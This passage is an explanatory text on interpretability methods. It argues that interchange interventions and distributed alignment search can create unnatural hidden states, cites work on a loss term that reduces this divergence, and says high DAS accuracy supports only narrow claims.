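Interchange interventions copy real values, but they can combine them into a hidden state that the network never produces. Suppose that all natural hidden states lie in a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustive swapping eventually produces states outside the natural region, for nearly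 every shape of region except a box aligned with the coordinates. In experiments with Boundless DAS and two other common methods, they also found that the natural and altered distributions were farther apart than two natural samples.

Some of these departures are harmless, for example when the next layer multiplies the unusual part by zero. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. The network may then give the predicted answer through a route it never otherwise uses, and we can't distinguish this from a real match by accuracy alone.

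In the "and" network, swapping h_1 produced the state (0.60, 0.94), which no input generates. Swapping y_1 produced (0.60, 1.28), which the input (1, 1) generates without any swap.

Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In the seven-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues studied, this reduced the divergence from natural states without lowering accuracy. In small synthetic tasks, a modified version also improved accuracy on inputs unlike those in training. The term would not reliably prevent parasite features, because a swap can produce a hidden state that occurs naturally, but only on other inputs.

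These problems limit how much an accuracy figure can support. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how language models keep track of people's pronouns, and takes high accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) interprets DAS more narrowly, as a test of whether a hypothesis reproduces the network's behaviour across pairs of inputs under a specified family of interventions. The narrower reading fits the evidence better, since high-accuracy maps have matched algorithms to untrained networks and have matched carries to directions that a model barely needs for addition.
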